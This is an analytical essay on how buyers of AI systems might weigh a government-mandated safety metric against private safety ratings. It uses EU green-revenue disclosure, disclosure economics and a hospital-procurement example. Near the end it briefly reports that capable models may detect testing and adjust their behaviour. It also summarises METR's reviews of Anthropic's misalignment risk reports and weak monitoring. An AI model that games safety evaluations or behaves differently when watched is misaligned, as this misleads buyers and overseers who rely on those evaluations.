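# Government-mandated AI safety metrics and private safety ratings: which would buyers follow when the two disagree?

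## The two kinds of measure and what it means for one to outweigh the other

Governments have begun to test AI models, and private organisations rate AI companies and certify AI products using their own methods. Organisations that buy AI systems can learn about safety from both sources, but the results may disagree. Suppose a hospital plans to buy one of two systems that summarise patient records for its doctors. System A scores 80 out of 100 on an official safety test, and System B scores 50. An independent auditor gives A 50 and B 80.

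A mandated metric is a measure that a government defines and that sellers must disclose. A developer's score on the official test would be one if the law required every developer to publish it. The auditor's score is a private rating, a judgement by a non-government body under its own method. A conflict case is a choice in which one of the two is good and the other bad. Nobody can yet observe how AI buyers resolve such a case with a real mandated metric, because the main US and European laws have not created one. The closest evidence comes from investors. The European Union requires many companies to publish a government-defined measure of how green their revenue is, while commercial agencies rate the same companies in other ways.

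### Green revenue and ESG ratings

The EU Taxonomy is the EU's legal list of economic activities that can count as environmentally sustainable, with technical criteria for each. To qualify, a listed activity must contribute substantially to one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change, and do no significant harm to the other five. The company must also meet minimum social safeguards. Green revenue is the share of a company's revenue that comes from activities meeting all of these criteria. If a manufacturer with €100 million in revenue earns €60 million from listed activities but only €20 million from activities that pass every test, its green revenue is 20%.

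The company works out this figure from its own accounts. Nipper, Ostermaier and Theis (2022), in *Mandatory Disclosure of Standardized Sustainability Metrics*, compare the rules to government-backed accounting standards. A company within the law's scope must publish the figure even when it is zero, and any revenue it cannot show to be green counts as "brown". Buying carbon credits does not improve the figure, since the Taxonomy rules out offsetting. The weakness, as the rules stood in 2022, was that no independent auditor had to confirm the figure, although companies were liable for mismeasurement. Nipper and colleagues still call the metric "tamper-proof", which seems too strong for a figure that rests on the company's own classification of its activities.

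An ESG rating is a private score of a company's environmental, social and governance record, or of the risks it runs in those areas. Rating agencies draw on company reports, questionnaires, news coverage and their own estimates, and each decides what to include and how much weight to give it. No law makes the company publish the result. Some ratings are solicited by the company, which can pick a flattering rater and stay silent about a poor result. Nipper and colleagues treat ESG ratings as this kind, but large agencies also rate companies without being asked and sell the scores to investors, and a company cannot keep those scores secret.

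In finance, the two measures can conflict without anyone making a mistake. An airline that buys carbon credits may raise its ESG rating and still report almost no green revenue, because the rating agency counts offsets and the Taxonomy does not.

Green revenue also differs from a solicited rating in that a government defines it and the company cannot withhold it. A measure can have one of these features without the other. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, suggests that public or private bodies might grade or certify AI systems. Its models include Energy Star, a US government label for efficient products that manufacturers apply for voluntarily, and LEED, a certificate for green buildings from a private non-profit. So an investor who trusts green revenue over a rating may be trusting the government, or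 may be reasoning that bad figures stay visible under a disclosure law. Only the second reason would also apply to a private rater that published every result.

### Measures of AI safety

The closest thing to an official AI safety measure in the United States is testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. The companies take part voluntarily, so these evaluations are official but are not mandated metrics.

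Private measures are more varied. Company scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grade a developer as a whole. Product certificates, such as the Swiss Digital Trust Label, cover a particular service whose provider has applied for one. Certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's procedures for managing AI. Public benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, apply a fixed set of tests to many models. An audit covers whatever the client and the auditor agree to check.

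*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) scored ten instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels, on whether they give the market a signal, among other things. Six received "none", three "partial", and only the Digital Trust Label "strong". HELM Safety did well on measurement but received "none" for market signal, which seems right, since a purchasing officer cannot do much with a table of benchmark results. However, the scores are the group's own judgements, and the paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and argues for a new certification scheme, which gave the group some reason to find fault with existing instruments.

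A company scorecard and a test of one model measure different things, so a developer can do well on the scorecard while its model does badly on the test, or the reverse. For example, a developer with excellent whistleblower protection and a published plan for emergencies can release a model that invents drug doses. Neither measure covers the product as the hospital would run it, which includes the model, the vendor's instructions to it, its access to patient records and the doctors who may or may not check its summaries. Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that evaluators nearly always examine the model and seldom this wider system.

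The hospital therefore needs to find out what each score measures before it weighs them. If the official test concerned the underlying model and the auditor looked at how each vendor handles records, both scores for A could be right, because a good model can come from a vendor that is careless with records. The average of 80 and 50 would then measure neither, and the hospital would do better to ask which problem it can fix itself, a weak model or careless record handling.

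### What the law requires in December 2026

Neither the EU nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a standard safety score. CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026: six US state bills (some enacted, one vetoed), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic. The four duties that recur are to write a safety framework, assess the risks of models, take steps to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, often in redacted form. The nine include no national law from Asia, so the comparison doesn't show whether China or South Korea, for example, requires a standard score.

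Most of what developers must publish is prose they design themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's law, SB 53, relies on companies to devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies the power to verify. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the three states put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These companies publish a framework and, for each new model, a transparency report that states how far outside evaluators were involved. A hospital could read two of these reports and find no numbers to compare.

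AI law so far requires companies to report but doesn't set a common metric. Sustainability reporting in Europe went through a similar stage. From 2017 an EU directive required large companies to report on sustainability but left them "much discretion on what and how to report", as Nipper and colleagues put it. The EU Taxonomy later supplied the common metric.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring its largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements, and the developer writes the framework, so a clean audit of a lax framework could look much the same to the hospital as a clean audit of a cautious one. Compulsory outside evaluation has also been contentious. CSIS reports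 that legislators in California and New York included it in their bills at some stage and then removed it.

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The same argument supports stopping at disclosure and not mandating a metric. A compulsory score is about as prescriptive as disclosure gets, and a test that separates good models from bad ones this year may not do so next year.

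The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, originally from August 2026. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported in April that the European Parliament and Council were broadly aligned on postponing most of these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center notes that the regime relies broadly on the manufacturer's own declaration that its system conforms. Buyers cannot use such a declaration to judge which of two conforming systems is safer.

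At the US federal level there are promises and bills. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

Congress is considering three serious AI bills, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who does the testing and what happens as a result.

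- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to standards that the government sets. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent verifiers, and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced in July, called for model cards (short documents describing a model) and independent audits under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

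Hashim and colleagues describe standards, approvals and blocking powers in these bills, but no published score. Under a licensing regime, every model on sale has a licence, so the licence gives the hospital no reason to prefer A to B. The bills could therefore make AI safer without producing a metric that competes with private ratings.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy paper, comes closer. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. A hazard level would be official and standard, but it would be an odd guide for buyers because it grades how dangerous a model could be, not how well the developer has contained the danger. A high-hazard model with strong safeguards may be a better buy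 than a low-hazard model with none.

### Three meanings of "outweigh"

If a future law created a mandated metric, "it outweighs private ratings" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

"Outweigh" could mean that the official score affects buyers' choices more than the auditor's score does when each varies alone. To test this, a researcher holds the auditor's score fixed, raises the official score from bad to good, and measures how much the chance of purchase changes, then repeats the test with the two scores swapped. If the official score changes the chance by 20 percentage points and the auditor's score changes it by 10, the official score outweighs the auditor's in this sense.

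It could also mean that more buyers follow the metric when the two measures conflict. If product A has the good official score and product B has the good private rating, more buyers choose A. This is the same as saying that the metric has the larger average effect, provided that each measure has only two levels, good and bad, and the researcher tests all four combinations. In that case, the difference between the two average effects equals the difference in purchase probability between A and B.

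The condition fails when the baselines differ, and with voluntary ratings they easily do. A company can hide a poor solicited rating, so a researcher may reasonably compare a good rating with no rating at all. Nipper and colleagues do this in their main predictions for investors: they compare much green revenue with little, but a high rating with none. The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Take these invented purchase probabilities for a single system:

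| Official score | Private rating | Chance of purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 60% |
| Good | None | 55% |
| Bad | Good | 40% |
| Good | Bad | 25% |

When the two measures conflict, these buyers favor the system with the good private rating over the one with the good official score, by 40% to 25%. They do so even though raising the official score from bad to good adds 20 points when the private rating is good, while adding a good private rating where there was none adds only 5. The second figure understates the private rating's influence because these buyers barely notice a missing rating but strongly avoid a bad one. Buyers see bad results much more often from unsolicited ratings than from solicited ones, so it matters a good deal whether the private rating was solicited.

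The third meaning is exclusion by rule. If the hospital's purchasing policy bars any system that scores under 60 on the official test, the hospital rejects B without considering the auditor's rating. Among the systems that pass, the official score may have no further influence. In that case, a researcher who studied only the hospital's shortlist would wrongly conclude that buyers ignore the official score, because the shortlist omits the systems that the rule excluded.

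Private measures can be gates too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give the example of SOC 2, a private standard for auditing how service companies protect customer data. Large corporate buyers began to demand SOC 2 reports from their suppliers, and the standard became nearly compulsory, though no law required it. A hospital could also set a gate of each kind. If both thresholds were 60, A would fail on the auditor's score and B on the official one, so the hospital would buy neither.

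### How much weight each measure deserves

All three meanings concern what buyers do. Judging whether buyers act sensibly requires a benchmark, and statistics has a standard one for combining two imperfect measurements of the same thing.

Assume that the official test and the auditor both try to measure one quantity, the true safety of the system, on the same scale from 0 to 100. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent. The typical size of an error is the standard error, and its square is the error variance. The best weighted average then gives each measure a weight in proportion to the inverse of its error variance. With m for the metric, r for the rating, and s_m and s_r for their standard errors:

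estimate = (m/s_m² + r/s_r²) / (1/s_m² + 1/s_r²)

For System A, the metric is 80, with a standard error of 10, and the rating is 50, with a standard error of 20. The variances are 100 and 400, so the metric should get four times the weight of the rating. The estimate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74. System B has a metric of 50 and a rating of 80, with the same standard errors, so its estimate is 56 and the hospital should buy A. The metric outweighs the rating here only because it is more precise, and its official status doesn't affect the calculation.

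More raters change the result. If four auditors with independent errors give A an average of 50, the standard error of that average is 20/√4 = 10, the same as the metric's. The average and the metric now deserve equal weight, and the estimate for A drops to 65. If the same four auditors give B an average of 80, the estimate for B is also 65, and the hospital has no reason to prefer either on these estimates.

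But private raters often read the same company documents and use the same benchmarks, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If each of n ratings has error variance s² and any two of their errors have correlation c, the variance of their average is s²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. With four raters, s² = 400 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 400 × 2.5/4 = 250, compared with 100 if the raters were independent. This brings the estimate for A back up to about 71.

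| Private evidence | Standard error of the private average | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 20 | 74 | 56 |
| Four ratings, independent errors | 10 | 65 | 65 |
| Four ratings, errors correlated at 0.5 | 15.8 | 71 | 59 |
| Any number of ratings, errors correlated at 0.5 (the limit) | 14.1 | 70 | 60 |

At that correlation, four raters provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and no number of additional raters would persuade the hospital to choose B. Agreement among private raters therefore deserves less deference than the number of raters suggests.

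These estimates depend quite a bit on their assumptions, one of which is that neither measure is biased. Developers may train their models to do well on a known official test, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that capable models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. If A's official score were 20 points too high for these reasons, the corrected estimate for A would be 58, and its lead over B would shrink from 18 points to 2. Solicited ratings have their own bias. B's 80 may be the best of several ratings that its vendor paid for, and the hospital should mark it down if it suspects this.

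The other doubtful assumption is that both measures concern the same quantity. A scorecard can be perfectly accurate about a company and still be a poor guide to one of its products. The rating's standard error for the hospital's purposes might then be 30, which would cut its weight to a tenth of the total and raise the estimate for A to 77. A certificate based on the product in use at similar hospitals could have a standard error of 5. It would then get four times the metric's weight, and if it also gave A a 50, the estimate would be 56.

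## The case that a mandated metric would prevail

In the hospital's calculation, the official score outweighed the auditor's only because it was more precise. To expect a mandated metric to prevail more generally, we need a reason why buyers would rely on it even when a private rating is just as accurate. There are four possible reasons. A mandate makes sellers disclose bad results they would otherwise omit, and a single definition lets buyers compare sellers. A public rule also stops sellers from picking the most flattering rater. Finally, buyers may want to choose as others do and to be able to defend their choice afterwards. Nipper and colleagues found in an experiment that green revenue influences investors more than a rating does when the two disagree, and any of these reasons might help explain that.

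### Compulsion and silence

When publication is voluntary, buyers see mostly good results. Nipper and colleagues point out that companies seldom report poor sustainability ratings, so a good one does little to set a company apart from others that display one. Compulsory publication would show buyers the poor results as well. Without it, System B's vendor could show the hospital the auditor's 80 and leave out the official test, on which B scored 50. If the law made both vendors publish their official scores, the hospital would learn of the 50.

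In theory the hospital shouldn't need the law, because sellers would disclose quality voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but can withhold information. If he says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes by the same reasoning that the box holds exactly six. Every seller except the one with the worst box therefore does best to disclose, and a disclosure law adds nothing. Economists call this unravelling, since each disclosure makes buyers think less of the sellers who stay silent. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, the kind of seller with the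 most to gain from hiding.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who knows several facts about his product. The proof requires that the buyer can detect any withholding, which AI buyers can rarely do. A missing test result may mean that the developer did badly or that it never ran the test, and the second possibility is enough to stop the unravelling. A law that compels developers to run the test and publish the result removes that ambiguity. But a law that only compels them to publish the results of tests they have already run would give a developer worried about its results a reason not to run any.

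People also read too little into silence, even when they could infer that it means bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had players with private information decide whether to reveal it to others, who then acted on what they had or hadn't heard. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the receivers to act, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. Investors in the green revenue experiment were similarly lenient and preferred a company that disclosed no figure to one that disclosed a low figure.

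Suppose developers' scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and lenient buyers treat a developer that discloses no score as if it had scored 30. Every developer scoring below 30 then withholds its score. Their true average is 15, so buyers overrate them by 15 points on average, and a mandate would remove that error. If buyers were fully sceptical, there would be no error to remove. Hospitals are probably closer to the lenient buyers, because they buy a record system only once every several years and may never find out what a vendor left out. A national purchasing agency that runs hundreds of tenders gets more of the feedback that the players lacked.

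Policymakers have an easier remedy for undisclosed test results than a mandate. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, argues that they should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose its results. A purchasing agency could do this with one line in its tender rules that treats a missing score as a zero. This would work well for a test that everyone knows about, but less well for the hundreds of tests a developer might have run, because the agency cannot list them all.

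I think the better reply to the unravelling argument comes from a less famous result in the same paper by Milgrom. In it, buyers are fully rational but can absorb only a limited number of facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. Suppose two developers have each run five safety tests, and buyers have time to read only two scores from each. One developer scored 90, 85, 84, 83 and 82, and the other scored 90, 85, 40, 30 and 20. Both report 90 and 85. Buyers know the other three scores are at most 85, but they cannot tell the developers apart. A mandated metric would help because the seller would no longer choose which facts to report.

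Grossman also thinks disclosure laws can be useful when a product has so many possible defects that buyers have no idea what to ask. A hospital buying a language model is in much the same position. But he warns that broad disclosure laws can backfire, because sellers who fear lawsuits bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. That worry applies more to the long framework documents that developers now publish than it would to a single score.

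None of this helps the metric against an unsolicited rating, because a developer cannot hide a bad grade in the AI Safety Index any more than it could hide a bad official score. The government may still have better access, since a law can require the developer to hand over the model, while an outside group has to work from published documents and whatever the developer agrees to show it. But better access would help by making the metric more accurate, and the hospital's formula already includes accuracy.

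### One definition for every seller

A buyer comparing two products needs the difference between their scores, and a common metric can measure that difference well even if the individual scores are inaccurate. Suppose every rater is lenient or strict by about 15 points and also makes a random error of about 10 points on each product. System A is truly 20 points safer than System B. If one rater scores both, its leniency or strictness cancels out when the buyer subtracts one score from the other, and the typical error in the difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. If a different rater scores each system, the typical error is √(10² + 10² + 15² + 15²), or about 25 points. With normally distributed errors, the buyer would rank the systems correctly 92% of the time using one rater and 78% of the time using two.

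A mandated metric can deserve more weight in a choice between products even if it is no more accurate than the private ratings about any one product, because vendors hold different certificates. If one vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the other has the Digital Trust Label, a mandated score might be the only figure a hospital has for both.

Share price reactions provide some evidence that investors value a common definition. Michelon (2026), in *Do investors value mandatory sustainability reporting standards?*, describes a study of share prices around four events in the making of the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, a detailed common rulebook for what companies disclose. Over three days, the average company's shares rose 0.301% more than expected, or about €17.8 million in market value. The reaction was stronger where companies had previously reported similar issues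 inconsistently. Prices reacted negatively when later events weakened or delayed the standards, although Michelon advises caution about that part of the analysis.

Investors had often reacted badly to earlier and broader disclosure mandates. Michelon suggests that they reacted better to the new standards because these make information easier to interpret and compare, which would mean that having a common definition matters more than making disclosure compulsory. But the study measures what investors expected from the standards, before there were several years of results to judge. It also doesn't compare the standards with private ratings. Rating agencies can use the standardised data in their own scores, so investors might welcome the standards and keep using ratings as before, or even trust the ratings more.

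A private benchmark such as HELM Safety allows comparison as well as a government metric does, because the leniency of either one cancels out when buyers compare sellers. But a private benchmark cannot guarantee that it covers every seller. A small company that sells medical software may not appear in any index, and a buyer who wants to compare it with a large rival then has to rely on whatever each of them supplies. A legal duty on every seller would solve this, but a metric with the $500 million revenue threshold of the state frontier laws would leave out many of the companies that hospitals buy from.

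### No choice of rater

Private ratings disagree, so a developer that can choose among them can show buyers the most favorable one. Nipper and colleagues note that some agencies each offer several ratings. Under a mandate, every developer faces the same test, so a buyer doesn't have to wonder how many other tests the developer tried first. On this view, a good official score deserves more trust than an equally good solicited rating, even if the two methods are equally precise.

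But a rule that fixes the measure can still leave sellers considerable freedom in applying it. Companies calculate their own green revenue, and an AI developer might choose which version of a model to submit, which safety filters to switch on, or how many attempts to count. A private rating comes from someone other than the developer, and Nipper and colleagues expect an independent agency's involvement to make a rating look more credible than an unchecked company report. If developers ran the official test themselves, the mandate would remove the choice among examiners, but it would also remove the independent check.

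The natural solution is for someone other than the developer to run the test. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would solve the problem. Whether the independent verifiers in the other two bills would solve it depends on who picks them. A developer that could choose from a list of approved organisations would have much the same reason to look for a lenient one as it has now.

Buyers can also take the choice of rater away from sellers without a law. The hospital could name one auditor in its tender and accept no other. For a large buyer, this seems to me about as good as a mandate. But a small buyer may not know which auditor to name, and a vendor with 200 customers would have to undergo many audits if each customer named a different auditor.

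### Choosing as others choose

Buyers may also care what other buyers do. A hospital that uses the same system as its neighbours can share training and advice with them, and can expect the vendor to stay in business. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed how such a motive leads people to give more weight to information that everyone has. In the paper's model, a public signal is one that all buyers see and know that the others see, while a private signal is one that only a single buyer sees. Either kind of signal can come from a government or a company.

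Each of many buyers settles on a number, such as its valuation of System A. It loses by being far from the true value, and also by being far from the other buyers' numbers. The coordination motive r, between 0 and 1, is the relative importance of matching the others. The buyer's best choice is then:

choice = (1 − r) × (own estimate of the true value) + r × (expected average choice of the others)

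The public signal y has precision a, and the buyer's own signal x has precision b, where precision is the inverse of the error variance. As in the hospital's formula, the best estimate of the true value is (ay + bx)/(a + b).

Now suppose that every buyer puts a weight of k on its own signal and 1 − k on the public one. The errors in individual signals cancel across a large number of buyers, so each buyer expects the average choice to be k × (own estimate) + (1 − k) × y. Putting this into the first equation gives the buyer's own signal a weight of (1 − r + rk) × b/(a + b). In equilibrium that weight must equal k, and solving for k gives b(1 − r)/(a + b(1 − r)). The rest of the weight goes to the public signal:

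weight on the public signal = a/(a + b(1 − r))

If the public and private signals are equally precise (a = b = 1) and buyers care only about the truth, they give the public signal half the weight. If they care equally about matching other buyers (r = 0.5), they give it two thirds, although it is no more accurate than before, because it is evidence about both the product and what other buyers think. Suppose a buyer's own signal is 50 and the public score, which is equally precise, is 80. The buyer estimates the true value at 65, and so expects other buyers' own signals to average 65. Those buyers have also seen the 80, so the buyer should expect their average estimate to be 72.5. Its best guess at what they expect each other to estimate is even closer to 80.

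| Coordination motive r | Weight on a public signal as precise as the buyer's own | Weight on a public signal a quarter as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 71% |

With four independent auditors, the hospital's estimates for A and B tied at 65. If only this hospital had seen the auditors' reports, a coordination motive of 0.5 would break the tie, giving A 70 and B 60. A strong enough motive can make buyers follow a metric much cruder than their own information, as the last column of the table shows.

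Real people also favor the public signal, but by less than the model predicts. Cornand and Heinemann (2013), in *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information*, ran an experiment in which the best action was a weighted average of the true state and the expected actions of others. On average, subjects put more weight on the public signal than on the private one, and that weight grew as coordination became more important. It stayed below the equilibrium level because subjects underestimated how much the public signal revealed about other people's beliefs. The forecast of two thirds for r = 0.5 is therefore probably too high, even if the rest of the model fits AI buyers.

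A more serious difficulty is that a published private rating is also public. If every hospital reads the same AI Safety Index and knows that the others read it, the index should get extra weight for the same reason an official score does. If these two are the only sources and are equally precise, all buyers have the same information and reach the same estimate. Wanting to match the others then has no effect, and buyers give each source half the weight whatever the value of r. Morris and Shin's result favours the metric only if buyers consult different raters or receive audit reports that other buyers don't see.

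It is hard to predict whether buyers would converge on the mandated metric. Hellwig and Veldkamp's *Knowing What Others Know* finds that people who want to coordinate their actions also want to coordinate on what information they acquire. Buyers who start with different raters therefore have a reason to converge on one source. An official metric that every seller must publish is a natural candidate, but so is a private standard that large buyers already demand, such as SOC 2.

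Some buyers may want to choose differently from the others. A bank might prefer a different model from its competitors' so that one newly discovered attack cannot disable all of them at once. Morris and Shin also analyze this case, and their result reverses. Buyers who want to differ put extra weight on information that only they have.

Where most buyers follow the metric, its errors do more harm, because they push all of those buyers the same way, whereas an error in one hospital's audit misleads only that hospital. Morris and Shin show that making public information more precise can even leave people further from the truth on average, because they then neglect what they know themselves. But this happens only when a is less than b(2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than an eighth of b. Improving a mandated metric could therefore do harm only if the metric were less than an eighth as precise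 as what buyers already know.

### Having a defence

A purchasing officer may worry more about what happens if the system harms a patient than about what other hospitals buy. An officer who relied on the official score can tell an inquiry that they followed the government's own measure. This motive could favour the metric even when everyone reads the same private ratings, because it depends on which measure the inquiry will treat as the standard. If the officer gives a weight of d to staying close to the official score and 1 − d to being right, the score's total weight is d + (1 − d) × a/(a + b), where a and b are the precisions of the official score and the private ratings. If the two are equally precise and d = 0.5, the total weight is three quarters.

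This account of office behaviour is plausible, but it has much less support than the argument from coordination. The experiment by Cornand and Heinemann rewarded people for matching others, which is different from fearing blame. It is also unclear whether an official score is the best defence against blame. That would depend on how much the public trusts government certifiers, and a certificate from a respected auditor might work as well.

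When the two scores disagree, the purchase is also harder to defend. An officer who bought System A could cite its official score of 80, but would have to explain why the hospital ignored an auditor who gave it a 50. Buying System B would mean explaining why the hospital ignored the official score. The easiest choice to defend may be a third system with no bad score from anyone, even if the hospital's own estimate puts it slightly below A.

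## The case that private ratings would keep or gain the upper hand

Private raters choose what to measure, so a buyer may find a rating closer to its own concerns and follow it over the mandated metric. The arguments for the mandated metric depend mostly on who must publish it and who sees it, and a metric can have those advantages while measuring something a particular buyer doesn't much care about. Even in the investor study by Nipper and colleagues, ratings had some effect beyond that of green revenue.

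### What a fixed number leaves out

A government that publishes a single score has to decide how much each part of it counts, and buyers may disagree. Suppose the official score is the average of three tests: accuracy in summarising documents, resistance to hacking, and privacy. System A gets 60, 90 and 90, and System B gets 90, 30 and 30, so their official scores are 80 and 50. A hospital would run either system on a closed network with its own security staff, so it mostly worries about wrong summaries. If it gives accuracy a weight of 80% and the other two tests 10% each, A gets 66 and B gets 78. An auditor who specialises in hospitals could therefore prefer B, and the hospital would be right to agree, even though every official measurement was correct.

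Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a similar argument against standardising ESG ratings. People care about different things, so no single set of weights can suit everyone. They also worry that companies would meet the standard measure without fixing the problem it was meant to track. If regulators judged discrimination by the share of managers from disadvantaged groups, for example, a company could reach the required share and still mistreat people.

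But the government could publish the three results separately, and the hospital could apply its own weights without an auditor. Private ratings also have some of the same faults as an official average. Berg and colleagues found that ESG scores behave much like weighted averages, so a company can make up for treating one group worse by treating another better. Private raters have the greatest advantage where the official test omits something. In 2012, for example, US insurers introduced a crash test that the government's star ratings lacked.

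Private raters can also replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature or an agency. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic's models had by then scored so close to the top of its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests were no longer useful. A law that named those tests would now require companies to publish nearly identical results. In the hospital's formula, the metric started with an error variance of 100 and the private rating with 400. If changes in the technology added 300 to the metric's variance before the government revised the metric, the two would deserve equal weight.

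A legislature could avoid much of this delay by mandating publication and letting an agency update the test. Berg and colleagues also object that standardisation would discourage research into better measures. This seems right if the official metric displaces private ratings, but less so if raters can still sell buyers a better measure.

Raters can also set a higher standard than the law. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that companies may do only what regulation requires, because they see no reward for doing more. This is a good argument against relying on a licence or a pass mark, but a weaker one against a published score, since a developer that scores 95 can still distinguish itself from one that scores 65.

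Finally, buyers may not trust the government that sets the test. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. A French hospital could wonder whether such a body would be equally strict with US and European developers, and a US hospital might wonder whether the test would survive the next election. A private rater with no stake in national competition or elections could be more credible, but it needs money and access to the models, and it can become dependent on whoever provides them.

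### What METR learned from Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published some of the most detailed private judgements of a developer. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to "low", from "very low" in its previous report. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

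Anthropic supports this rating in its *Risk Report* (2026) by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The company also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm that might otherwise occur.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The version they read included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think the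 company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR and Anthropic thus agreed that the risk was low, but METR's reason is less reassuring to buyers about future models. Good safeguards may keep the risk low for the next model too, whereas a risk that is low because of limited capabilities may rise when the developer releases something more capable. A single safety score, such as 85, would not show buyers which reason applied.

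METR could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Its review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR could question the company's reasoning but had no wider access to the records behind it.

That access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive.

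With more access, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a second subject, the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private evidence differed. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public version was therefore consistent with the central estimate, but a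 reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up, such as 1.3.

METR (2026) had found a plainer mistake in May, when it reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. A rule requiring Anthropic to publish only its conclusion would have revealed none of this to buyers.

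Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that buyers shouldn't put much trust in a reviewer that works as closely with a company as METR does with Anthropic. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, some of its staff have close social ties to the developers' employees, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it isn't just being friendly. But METR could still soften its language for fear of losing access, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

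The terms of publication also matter. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. This is reassuring about that review, but buyers never see reviews that a company vetoes. For the November review, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing.

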